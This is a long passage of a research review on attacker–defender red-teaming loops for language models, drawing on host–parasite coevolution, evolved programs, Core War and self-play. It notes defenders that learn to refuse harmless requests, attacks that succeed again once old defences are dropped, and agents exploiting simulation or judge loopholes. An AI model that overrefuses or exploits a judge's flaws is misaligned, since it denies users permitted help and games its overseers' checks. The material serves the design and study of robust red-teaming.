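In an arms race, later hosts keep their old defences and add new ones, so the later the host, the harder it is for a given parasite to infect. Under fluctuating selection, host types cycle. Parasites adapt to whichever type is common, which gives rare types an advantage. As the rare types spread, parasites adapt to them and become less able to infect the earlier types, which can then return. Infection therefore peaks against hosts from the parasite's own time or the recent past, and is lower against hosts from further back or from the future.

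Diao and colleagues' language models show the arms-race pattern, but a short test can be misleading. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that phages (viruses that infect bacteria) on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and less able to infect bacteria from four months earlier. In a test covering only the last few weeks, this could have looked like an arms race. Three rounds of language-model training may also be too few to tell the difference.

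Averages can also mislead, because a population may hold several kinds of specialist whose differences cancel out. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, therefore tested individual bacteria and phages. For each of 12 cultures, they took 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of six dates and tested all 14,400 pairings.

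### An arms race that slows down

The best-studied pair is the soil and plant bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported in 2002 that the two kept coevolving in the laboratory. Researchers grew them together in rich broth and regularly moved a sample to fresh broth. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews these experiments, which ran for about 450 bacterial generations. At first, a resistant type of bacterium would take over, then a phage that could infect it, and so on. Over time, the bacteria came to resist more types of phage, and the phages to infect more types of bacteria.

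*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall et al., 2011) found that this arms race does not last. The study combined cross-time infection data with sequences of the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which the phage uses to attach to the bacterium. Koskella and Brockhurst put the change at about 250 generations, when the range of resistance and the range of infectivity both levelled off, so an experiment stopped at generation 200 would have shown no sign of the arms race ending. After the change, types with different specialities became more and less common in turn. Fluctuating selection had been present from early on and became more important as the arms race slowed.

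Coevolution can improve a phage's abilities as well as keep it level with its host. *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* reports that Φ2's genes changed far faster when the bacteria could evolve too than when the phage faced an unchanging host. The genes involved in infection changed fastest. *The evolution of specificity in evolving and coevolving antagonistic interactions* (Poullain, Gandon and colleagues, 2008) found that phages evolved to infect a broader range of hosts under coevolution but not against a fixed host. A broad range required several mutations, which accumulated over repeated rounds of selection according to *Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* (2011). This is good evidence that an attacker can gain skills against an evolving opponent that it does not gain against a fixed one.

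Coevolved versions of Φ2 could infect more variants of the bacterial strain they had evolved with than the original phage could. However, none could infect any of the other *P. fluorescens* strains in a large and varied collection.

Many earlier experiments stalled almost immediately. Koskella and Brockhurst report that experiments with the laboratory bacterium *Escherichia coli* B and various phages went through only 0.5 to 1.5 cycles of resistance and renewed infection before the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome. One explanation is that defence was easier than attack. Phages attach to molecules on the cell's surface called receptors. Many different mutations can damage or remove a receptor, but a phage needs a specific change to bind to an altered receptor or a new one. Perez and colleagues expected attack to be easier than defence in language-model red-teaming.

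The imbalance can reverse within biology too. Some bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, an immune system that stores fragments of phage DNA and destroys whatever matches them. Because this defence has to recognise its target, phages readily escape it by changing the matching stretch of their DNA. If the comparison with AI holds, a defence that recognises known attacks should be easier to escape than one that removes something every attack needs, such as an e-mail assistant's ability to send private data to strangers.

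*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* compared bacteria facing one type of phage with bacteria facing two together. Resistance escalated only in the bacteria facing a single type, although phage infectivity rose in every treatment, from an average infection probability of 0.05% for phages from day 4 to 1.5% for those from day 12. This result is a reason for caution about the game-theoretic advice to train against a varied population of opponents, because variety may make broad progress harder even if it also prevents a defender from specialising too narrowly.

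### How the costs of resistance end arms races

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to fitness losses that grow as resistance and infectivity broaden. Bacteria often resist Φ2 by altering surface molecules, which impairs the molecules' other functions. Phages that can infect a broad range of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. Koskella and Brockhurst list other drawbacks of resistance that researchers have measured in bacteria, including a reduced ability to use carbon and greater vulnerability to other phages.

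Ashby, Gupta and Buckling (2014), in *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution*, model this with resistance genes that each reduce the chance of infection by a constant factor but also slow reproduction. A simplified version shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a host without resistance has an 80% chance of infection, each gene halves that risk, and each gene cuts reproduction by 10%. Multiplying the chance of escaping infection by the rate of reproduction gives a rough measure of success:

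| Resistance genes | Risk of infection | Rate of reproduction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A fourth gene would reduce the host's reproduction more than its added protection would increase it, so resistance stops increasing at three genes. If parasites then evolve a way round all three, the genes no longer protect the host but still slow its reproduction, and its success falls to 0.15. A host with no resistance has a success of 0.20, so selection favours losing the genes. Once few hosts carry them, parasites no longer benefit from being able to defeat them. If that ability reduces the parasites' own reproduction, they lose it too, and the old defence becomes useful again.

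Lopez Pascua and colleagues tested the role of fitness penalties by varying the food supply. They kept six cultures of *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 in rich broth and six in broth with a tenth of the nutrients, and moved all of them to fresh broth 12 times, once every two days. Five of the rich cultures showed an arms race, but only two of the poor ones did. In three of the poor cultures, resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a lasting trend. Their mathematical model suggests two causes. Scarce food makes resistance reduce bacterial fitness more, and it also keeps both populations small, so bacteria meet phages less often and gain less from resisting them. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

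The result in soil was similar. Resistance reduces bacterial fitness much more there than in broth, and Lopez Pascua and colleagues note that the same bacterium and phage show fluctuating selection in soil from an early stage. The Scientist's *Evolution outside the lab* reports that the bacteria resisted contemporary phages but had lost resistance to the original phage. A defender that passes every current test can therefore still fail against the first attack it learned to resist.

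*Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a recent review, argues that the fitness costs of an arms race would very likely drive either the phage or the bacterium extinct. In the long experiments with Φ2, however, the arms race slowed and both sides survived. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, another recent review, still treats arms races and fluctuating selection as the two main patterns of coevolution, and adds several less-studied ones.

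### Pond sediment and toxic newts

Biologists studying wild populations usually have no frozen samples of past hosts and parasites, but pond sediment can preserve both *Daphnia*, the water flea, and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa*. The parasite sterilises its host and later releases spores from the dead body. According to *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring*, these spores can stay infective in sediment for many decades. In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and parasites from successive layers of pond mud and tested the parasites on hosts from the same and neighbouring layers. Parasites were better at infecting hosts from their own layer, a pattern characteristic of fluctuating selection.

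Ashby and colleagues also treat this pair as an example of fluctuating selection rather than escalation. Each type of parasite specialises in certain lineages of water flea, and nobody has found one that infects them all. The researchers suggest that such breadth may reduce a parasite's fitness too much. Changes in a pond's water fleas over time could have other causes, such as temperature, but there is direct evidence that parasites can produce them. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* tracked resistance in a natural *Daphnia* population and showed experimentally that the locally dominant parasite played a major part in the changes.

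For long-lived animals, researchers can compare populations from different places instead of different times. In western North America, some newts carry enough tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, that one could kill 10 to 20 people. Garter snakes in the same areas can eat them because the snakes have evolved changes in the proteins that the poison blocks. In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) measured the poison in 383 newts from 28 sites and compared it with existing data on the resistance of 2,449 snakes. Where newts were more toxic, snakes were generally more resistant (a rank correlation of 0.71), as expected in an arms race.

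Hanifin and colleagues then asked whether the newts and snakes could still affect each other's evolution. They counted a site as matched if eating a local newt could slow an average local snake to between 15% and 85% of its normal crawling speed. Below that range the snake is helpless, and above it the poison has no real effect. Ten of the 28 sites (36%) fell outside the range, all because the snakes were too resistant. At those sites, a small increase in toxicity would not stop newts from being eaten, and snakes would gain nothing from slightly more resistance.

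But only four of the ten sites look like the end of an arms race. At those four, the newts are fairly to highly toxic and the snakes are the most resistant known. In at least one of these snake populations, the extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid, so the snakes may have got ahead in a single step. At the other six sites, the newts have little or no poison and the snakes are only about as resistant as their ancestors. Those populations probably never entered an arms race, although they might have lost their poison and resistance after an earlier one. The share of sites where one side has clearly escaped is therefore nearer 14% than 36%.

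A survey of places is also weaker evidence about causes than an experiment. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) again found that newt poison and snake resistance match where the species live together, but the pattern also closely followed how the newt populations are related. Some of the variation in toxicity may therefore reflect the newts' ancestry and migration more than pressure from snakes.

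### How a virus gained a new way in

The clearest case of a new capability comes from phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli* and normally attaches to a receptor called LamB. In *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation*, Meyer and colleagues (2012) let the phage and its host evolve together to see whether lambda would evolve to use another receptor. They started 96 separate cultures and moved each to fresh medium every day for 20 days. In 24 of them, lambda evolved to enter through a different receptor, OmpF, after 12 days on average, according to the summary in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus*.

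Lambda needed several mutations to gain the new ability, but it did not have to acquire them all at once. Early mutations in its attachment protein improved its binding to LamB, so selection favoured them even before lambda could use OmpF. The mutations that let it use OmpF arose only after the bacteria had begun to produce less LamB. The bacteria's defence thus made a new kind of attack advantageous, and the earlier mutations had already brought lambda closer to it.

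Later experiments tested whether this sequence mattered. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* reports 24 new cultures, 12 in which lambda began with the original host and 12 in which the host was resistant from the start. Lambda gained the new route in three cultures in the first group and none in the second. These counts are small, and if the type of host made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about 11% of the time. But the phages facing resistant hosts also acquired fewer mutations in the same period, which supports the idea that a hard opponent from the outset gave them less to build on.

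*Sustained coevolution of phage Lambda and Escherichia coli* describes how, after lambda evolved its new route, coevolution spread to the inner membrane. The bacteria changed a protein there that lambda uses to get its DNA into the cell, and the phage evolved ways around that change too.

Lambda's gain is what the first section of this report calls attack skill. Selection had always rewarded infecting *E. coli*, and the virus evolved a new way to do it. This is an innovation, but it is not evidence that a contest produces abilities unrelated to the contest. None of these studies tests for anything like general ability, since a phage has no wider set of abilities to improve.

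### From species to trained models

Some of these results should carry over to red-teaming loops because they depend only on two sides adapting to each other. In any such system, a flat success rate between contemporaries doesn't show whether both sides are improving or neither is, and an early arms race may later turn into cycling. The number of generations doesn't carry over, because mutations arise at random and spread through a population, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights towards higher reward. The figure of 250 generations for bacteria therefore can't be used to estimate how many rounds of training a loop can run before it slows.

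A bacterium that alters a surface molecule loses some of the molecule's function, but refusing too much lowers a language model's reward only if the developer includes a penalty for it, as in Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red. That penalty recreates the condition that ends arms races in bacteria. Suppose a defender resists a certain disguise by refusing anything that resembles it, including some harmless requests. While the attacker uses the disguise, these refusals gain more reward than they lose. When the attacker moves on, they only lose reward, so training will tend to remove them, and the old attack may work again.

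A bacterium meets only the phages that are alive now, but developers store past versions of their models. They can therefore keep old attackers in the training mix, so that a defender never gains by dropping an old defence. They can also run a complete cross-time test on saved models. OpenAI did part of this when it compared checkpoints of GPT-Red.

Designers can also control the pressure on each side. The share of attacks in the defender's training data works like the frequency of predators, since a defender loses little reward from a weakness to attacks that are rare. If one side gets too far ahead, they can pause it or give the other an easier opponent for a while. The experiments with lambda suggest that the attacker's progress may depend on meeting a beatable opponent before a harder one. Keeping separate populations that exchange a few members might help too. In bacteria and phages,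 according to Koskella and Brockhurst, movement between populations of under about 1% per generation could speed up coevolution, while movement above about 10% made the populations too alike and removed the benefit.

The judge in a red-teaming loop has no counterpart in these studies. A phage succeeds only if its infection produces new phages, so it cannot succeed by producing something that merely looks like an infection. These studies therefore provide no estimate of how often a judge's mistakes will misdirect a loop, and biological arms races may look more reliable than those between models for that reason alone.

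## How competition between evolved programs stalls and what restores progress

Since about 1990, computer scientists have run artificial arms races by evolving programs, robot controllers or test cases against each other. Because the contests run on a computer, they can save every competitor, rerun the evolution and change one rule at a time. Much of the vocabulary for how attacker–defender loops fail, and many of the remedies, come from this work.

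The usual tool is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes (mutations), and repeats this for many generations. In competitive coevolution, two populations compete, and a candidate's score depends on how many opponents it beats. Researchers often use "hosts" for the candidates they want to improve and "parasites" for the opponents that test them. Hosts correspond to defenders and parasites to attackers.

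### Sorting networks and their parasites

In 1990, W. Daniel Hillis applied this approach to sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The fewer comparisons a network needs to sort every list, the better. The best hand-designed network for lists of 16 numbers at the time used 60. Hillis first evolved networks against random lists, and the best of them needed 64, according to *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge's 2004 thesis on coevolution.

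These networks were held back partly because the population got stuck on designs that no small change could improve. Also, after a few generations nearly every network could sort nearly every test list, so most tests no longer separated good networks from bad ones. Hillis then let the lists evolve too, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort. The lists increasingly exposed the networks' weaknesses, so no design stayed good enough for long. This time evolution found a network with 61 comparisons.

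The result raised hopes because nobody had to design the tests. If researchers can tell which program won a contest, they can use two populations to evaluate each other without a formula for quality. Red-teaming loops are based on the same hope that competition can replace hand-designed tests.

However, Hillis's problem was unusually favourable. A network sorts every list of 16 numbers if it sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, so he could test the best network of each generation exhaustively. Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. Hillis also placed his populations on a grid where candidates competed only with their neighbours. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that such layouts have succeeded where other forms of coevolution fail, so his lists and networks might have done worse without the grid.

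### Measuring progress when the opponents keep changing

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller used simulated pursuers and evaders to study how to measure progress in coevolution. As with bacteria and phages, scores against contemporaries don't show whether either side is improving. A population's score can rise even when both populations are getting worse, if its opponents are getting worse faster.

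Cartlidge compares this to A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England and Wales. The pass rate had risen for 21 years in a row, while the exams changed with the syllabus. He suggests giving a small group of pupils the same secret exam every year.

Cliff and Miller's solution was the CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponent") plot, an early form of cross-time test. They pitted the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation and shaded a grid by the results. A smooth gradient from light to dark indicates progress, diagonal bands indicate cycling, and a uniform shade indicates no change. Cartlidge found that these plots can be ambiguous and recommends using other measures alongside them.

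A CIAO plot also shows results only against past opponents. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish historical progress (improvement against earlier opponents) from global progress (improvement against all opponents, including unfamiliar ones). A defender that resists every old attack has made historical progress but may still fail against attacks from unfamiliar opponents.

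According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that chased each other in earlier experiments usually cycled, with both sides abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

### Mediocre stable states

Populations can also stop improving while still playing badly, a problem that Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called "mediocre stable states" in the title of a 1998 paper. Cartlidge illustrates it with two populations of chess players that try to win as White but lose on purpose as Black. Every player wins half its games, as two equally matched grandmasters might. A player that started trying to win as Black would gain only if it could beat opponents who already try to win as White. Small improvements rarely turn a loss into a win, so the arrangement can last.

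His other example is a game in which one population produces heads or tails and the other predicts which. The ideal predictor guesses each half the time and is right 50% of the time. But predictors also average 50% if half of them always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, even though any one of them would lose every round to an opponent that always produced the opposite. This split also tends to persist, because if heads-guessers became more common, the other population would gain by producing more tails, which would favour the tails-guessers again.

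In 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed to get populations out of mediocre stable states, but combining remedies for other failures helped in his experiments.

### The numbers game

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) reproduced several of these failures in games so simple that the right answer is obvious. In the simplest, each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Evolution that directly rewarded the number of ones would solve this easily. A coevolutionary algorithm receives only wins and losses, but the experimenter can measure each player's strength by counting its ones.

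Cartlidge used this game to study loss of gradient, or disengagement. He made it easier for parasites to improve by giving a mutated digit a 75% chance of becoming a one in parasites and a 50% chance in hosts. In a typical run, the populations disengaged twice, once for about 25 generations and once for about 250. While they were disengaged, selection was random, and mutation moved the parasites towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' chance to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

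This decay is worse than the loss of gradient in GRPO, which only stalls learning. Evolving populations keep mutating, so they lose skills they already had.

A version with two numbers per player, in which the higher total wins, shows how overspecialisation can happen. *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, by Funes and Pujals, calls this the sum game. Suppose every opponent in the loop is at (20, 30), for a total of 50. A player at (80, 20) beats them all and would still do so if its second number fell to 5, so selection does not prevent that drop. But an outsider with a total of 93 would lose to (80, 20) and beat (80, 5). Cartlidge's version of the problem involves tennis players whose opponents react slowly. The players evolve to hit the ball harder and harder, neglect accuracy and stamina, and then lose to an all-rounder.

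Watson and Pollack's third game produces intransitivity. Each player again has two numbers, but the number on which the players differ least decides the contest:

| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) against (4, 5) | 3 | 1 | (1, 6), because 6 > 5 |
| (4, 5) against (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | (4, 5), because 5 > 4 |
| (2, 4) against (1, 6) | 1 | 2 | (2, 4), because 2 > 1 |

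A population at (4, 5) could move to (1, 6) and then to (2, 4), beating its predecessor each time. It would end up lower on both numbers than when it started.

Funes and Pujals proved that progress is possible in such a game. They studied the simplest possible algorithm, in which a single player produces a random mutant, which replaces it if it wins. Over time, the player moves in the average direction of all the winning mutations. In the intransitive game, some winning mutations lower one of the numbers, but on average they raise both. If mutations are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, the average winning mutation raises each number by about 0.12, less than half the 0.30 in the sum game.

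The algorithm does worse in other games. If the winning mutations balance out exactly, the player wanders at random. Neither a larger population nor requiring each new player to beat several predecessors solved this in the cases that Funes and Pujals analysed. In a deceptive game, the average winning step leads towards players that lose to their own ancestors. Even in the intransitive numbers game, if the numbers are capped so that a best player exists, the algorithm can get close to that player but never settles there.

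### Old champions and shared rewards

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the hall of fame in 1997 to prevent cycling. It stores the best individual from each population after every generation. Later individuals face a sample of these stored individuals as well as current opponents, so they no longer benefit from dropping an old defence. Cartlidge reports that this improved results on several problems.

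But each new opponent has less influence on training as the archive grows. If the archive gains one champion per generation, the newest makes up 10% of it after 10 generations and 0.1% after 1,000. Training then becomes more like ordinary evolution against a fixed set of tests, and populations can get stuck again, as Hillis's first networks did.

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found a related problem with predator and prey robots in 1998. As Simione and Nolfi recount, robots that evolved against the whole archive of past opponents kept getting better at beating those opponents, but they were less effective than robots that evolved without the archive. Developers who keep adding old attackers to a defender's training could get the same result, and they would not detect it by testing the defender against those attackers.

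Later designs limit the archive. An algorithm Olsson proposed in 2001 admits an individual only if it beats every current and archived opponent. It also freezes one population until the other produces such a winner, which gives the side with the harder task more time to catch up.

Rosin and Belew's other remedy, competitive fitness sharing, protects unusual strategies. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among everyone who beats it. Suppose nine of ten attackers beat the same two defenders, while the tenth beats only a different one. If each win counted equally, the nine would score 2 each and the tenth would score 1, so its unusual attack might soon disappear. With sharing, the nine get 2/9 each and the tenth gets 1. Yu and colleagues' bonus for rarely used attack strategies has a similar purpose. Fitness sharing needs several opponents at once, and loops that train an attacker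 against many defenders already have them.

However, sharing makes the population varied without necessarily making any individual versatile. That is fine for attackers, since a developer can use many of them. But a company usually deploys only one defender, and Cartlidge notes that combining a population's specialised strategies into a general one is difficult.

### Holding back the stronger side

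Several remedies for disengagement stop one side from winning too completely. Rosin's phantom parasite slightly lowers the score of any individual that beats every opponent. Ficici and Pollack's friendly competitor adds a third population and scores test cases higher if they are hard for a hostile population and easy for a friendly one. A test gains nothing by being impossible for both. Cartlidge considers this method complicated, and it works only if a test can be easy for one population and hard for the other.

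John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's reduced virulence (2004) rewards parasites for less than total victory. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may run out of hosts. The reward is

reward = 2x/v − x²/v²

where x is a parasite's share of wins divided by the best parasite's share, and v is the virulence, which the experimenter sets between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when x equals v:

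| Wins relative to the best parasite (x) | Reward if v = 1 | Reward if v = 0.75 | Reward if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Reduced virulence helps, for example, when most parasites beat every host. The hosts can then be compared only by their results against the few parasites that lose to some of them. Ordinary selection removes those parasites, but reduced virulence lets them leave the most offspring.

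In Cartlidge's typical runs of the numbers game, setting v to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even when the parasites had the 90% advantage. With that advantage, setting v to 0.75 after the populations had separated had no effect, so the method can't be relied on to restore engagement once it is lost.

The experimenter also has to choose v in advance, but the right value depends on how unequal the two sides are and may change during a run. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud's autonomous virulence adaptation (2011) adjusts v to keep the population's average score near a target. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, it evolved good sorting networks and maze-solving agents with much less computation than an archive method.

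In red-teaming, holding back the attacker would reduce its reward for attacks that always succeed, which are the ones a developer most wants to find. The developer could still save these attacks and train the defender on them separately.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's substitution of the fittest needs no such setting. The algorithm measures disengagement, δ, as the difference between the two populations' average scores. If δ has risen since the last generation, the algorithm replaces some of the best individuals in the leading population with copies of its worst, and some of the worst in the trailing population with copies of its best. It also lowers every score in the leading population by δ and raises every score in the trailing one by δ, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.

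It replaces n × δ^(1/δ) individuals, rounded up, where n is the population size. In a population of 25, that is 1 individual when δ is 0.3 and 7 when δ is 0.5. When δ reaches 1, the swap leaves the populations unchanged, so this method also has to be applied before the two sides separate completely.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared substitution with autonomous virulence adaptation in the numbers game. They gave one side various advantages and ran each of 50 combinations 50 times. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs for 38 combinations, compared with 12 for the older method. Yet it did not produce stronger players: hosts reached the maximum in at least 40 runs for 20 combinations with substitution and 21 with the older method. One reason is that the older method often lost engagement only after the hosts had already reached the maximum. But the comparison also shows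 that keeping populations engaged does not necessarily improve the results. The paper tested substitution only in this simple game, where it caused sudden culls of the leading population that might be harmful in more realistic problems.

### Robots and digital parasites that grew more complex

Simione and Nolfi's own experiment is among the best evidence that competition can produce lasting progress. They evolved the neural networks of simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. Predators had to touch the prey as quickly as possible, and prey had to avoid them for as long as possible. Each population had 80 robots, and each phase of training went as follows:

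1. Choose 10 predators and 10 varied, successful prey.
2. Evolve the predators against those 10 prey for 100 generations.
3. Test the 10 evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey.
4. Keep the 80 best predators.

After every 500 generations, the two sides swapped roles. The third step is the important one because 70 of the prey had taken no part in that phase of training. A predator that had learned to exploit a quirk of its 10 training opponents but had become worse against the others would tend to lose its place.

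Simione and Nolfi ran this five times, for 150,000 generations each. By the end, predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey from their own generation, because the prey had improved as well. Against the final generation of opponents, predators improved significantly up to generation 80,000 and prey up to generation 120,000. A simpler version without the varied opponents also made progress, though its robots were weaker. An ordinary coevolutionary algorithm, which tested every robot against every opponent but had no filtering step, made no lasting progress after the first 10,000 generations.

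The robots' behaviour grew more complex too. They learned to anticipate their opponents, move unpredictably and reverse out of trouble. Simione and Nolfi measured complexity by how much the robots' speed and turning changed from moment to moment. It rose until about generation 90,000 and correlated strongly with performance (0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey). The correlation is limited evidence that the two are linked, because both rose over time and a robot that twitched at random would also score as complex. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that the measure is not general. The behaviours they describe are all useful for chasing or escaping, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether competition builds unrelated abilities.

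A red-teaming loop could use the filtering step by training a defender against some attackers and accepting the update only if the defender also did well against attackers not used in that round. But this would protect only against attacks similar to the ones held back.

Luis Zaman and colleagues (2014) studied a more open-ended contest in Avida, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. Hosts earned processing time by computing logic functions, and parasites took some of that time. A parasite could infect a host only if the two computed at least one function in common, so hosts could avoid infection by computing different functions. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites computed much more complex functions than hosts that evolved alone.

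Zaman and colleagues attribute this to a kind of memory in the parasite population, which retained genes that had worked against earlier hosts, much as a hall of fame retains past winners. Returning to an old, simple function therefore offered hosts little protection, and those that escaped tended to compute harder functions. The hosts' genomes also became better at producing new traits through mutation.

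These hosts gained more than skill at a single contest, but the simulation's rules made complex functions a form of defence. In a language-model loop, general ability would grow this way only if it helped a model attack or defend. For example, better reasoning might help a defender recognise a disguised request, but a defender that learned to refuse anything unusual would not need better reasoning.

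### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model instead of random mutation to evolve programs for Core War. In this 1984 game, programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. Warriors can overwrite their opponents' instructions, copy themselves or search for enemies. The simulated computer has its own programming language, so the warriors can't run on real machines.

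The process starts with one warrior. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the algorithm selects those that do best against the champions of earlier rounds. To preserve variety, it sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, then keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

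Generality here means the share of 317 human-written warriors that a warrior could beat or tie one on one. The loop did not use this score to select warriors, so the score was an outside measure, which most coevolution lacks.

Kumar and colleagues showed the need for such a measure in an experiment without an arms race, in which they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, because each had specialised in beating its own training opponent. Warriors that the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% on average.

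Kumar and colleagues found that average generality rose over repeated rounds, across 96 runs and at every length of opponent history they tried. One of the best evolved warriors beat about 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%.

Kumar and colleagues counted rock–paper–scissors cycles of three warriors and found 77% fewer when new warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one. Generality still rose when they faced only the latest champion, which fits Funes and Pujals' proof that a game can contain cycles and still allow progress. Fewer cycles are therefore a good sign, but tests against outside opponents are still needed.

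Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against human-written opponents, although their code stayed just as varied. This trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. If red-teaming loops behaved the same way, running several might add less variety than a developer expected, because attackers that looked different could miss the same weaknesses. Change also slowed within each run, which Kumar and colleagues partly expected because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing history, as it does in the hall of fame, where this is also a weakness.

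The web version of Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* suggests that such algorithms could help automate red-teaming. They would differ from most of the loops described so far, because Kumar and colleagues report no training of the language model, which did not receive the results of the battles either. Larger models gave no significant improvement in early trials. The progress came from selection and accumulated in the stored warriors.

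This kind of loop can therefore produce stronger attacks without making the model that writes them more capable. Testing the model before and after the run would show no change, so anyone checking for escalation would have to test the programs it wrote.

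## Whether self-play in games builds general ability

In Digital Red Queen, the language model that wrote the warriors was not trained on the results of their battles. Self-play does train the players, which are neural networks, on the results of their games. If competition can make a model more capable in general, the gain should appear in self-play.

### AlphaZero and hide-and-seek

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. In each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead from those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training teaches the network to suggest what the search chose and to predict who won, so later searches start from better suggestions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) recounts that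 the same method reached superhuman strength in all three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each resulting player could play only one.

A hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI makes a better case for escalation, because the players developed skills that nobody had asked for. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders scored +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers scored the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Players could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so. Their strategies developed in six stages:

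1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
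6. Hiders locked every box before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depended on a quirk of the simulation that let a player push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. Through competition, players learned to exploit a loophole in the rules as readily as they learned legitimate tool use. A flaw in a red-teaming loop's judge would be the same kind of loophole.

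Competition mattered, since agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations moved the boxes far less once they had the full range of observations. Fewer stages appeared when the arenas varied less, and some runs with small training batches never reached the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues expect no further stages in this environment because it offers a limited number of strategies.

To find out whether these skills were useful elsewhere, they gave the trained agents five new tasks. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by exploring:

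| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

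The last result is striking because these agents had built shelters in millions of games, and the tasks used the same objects, actions and physics as hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents reused some of what they had learned to perceive, but that their skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. Memory, as measured by the navigation tasks, improved as hide-and-seek training went on, but performance on the building tasks was unrelated to progress in the game.

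### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

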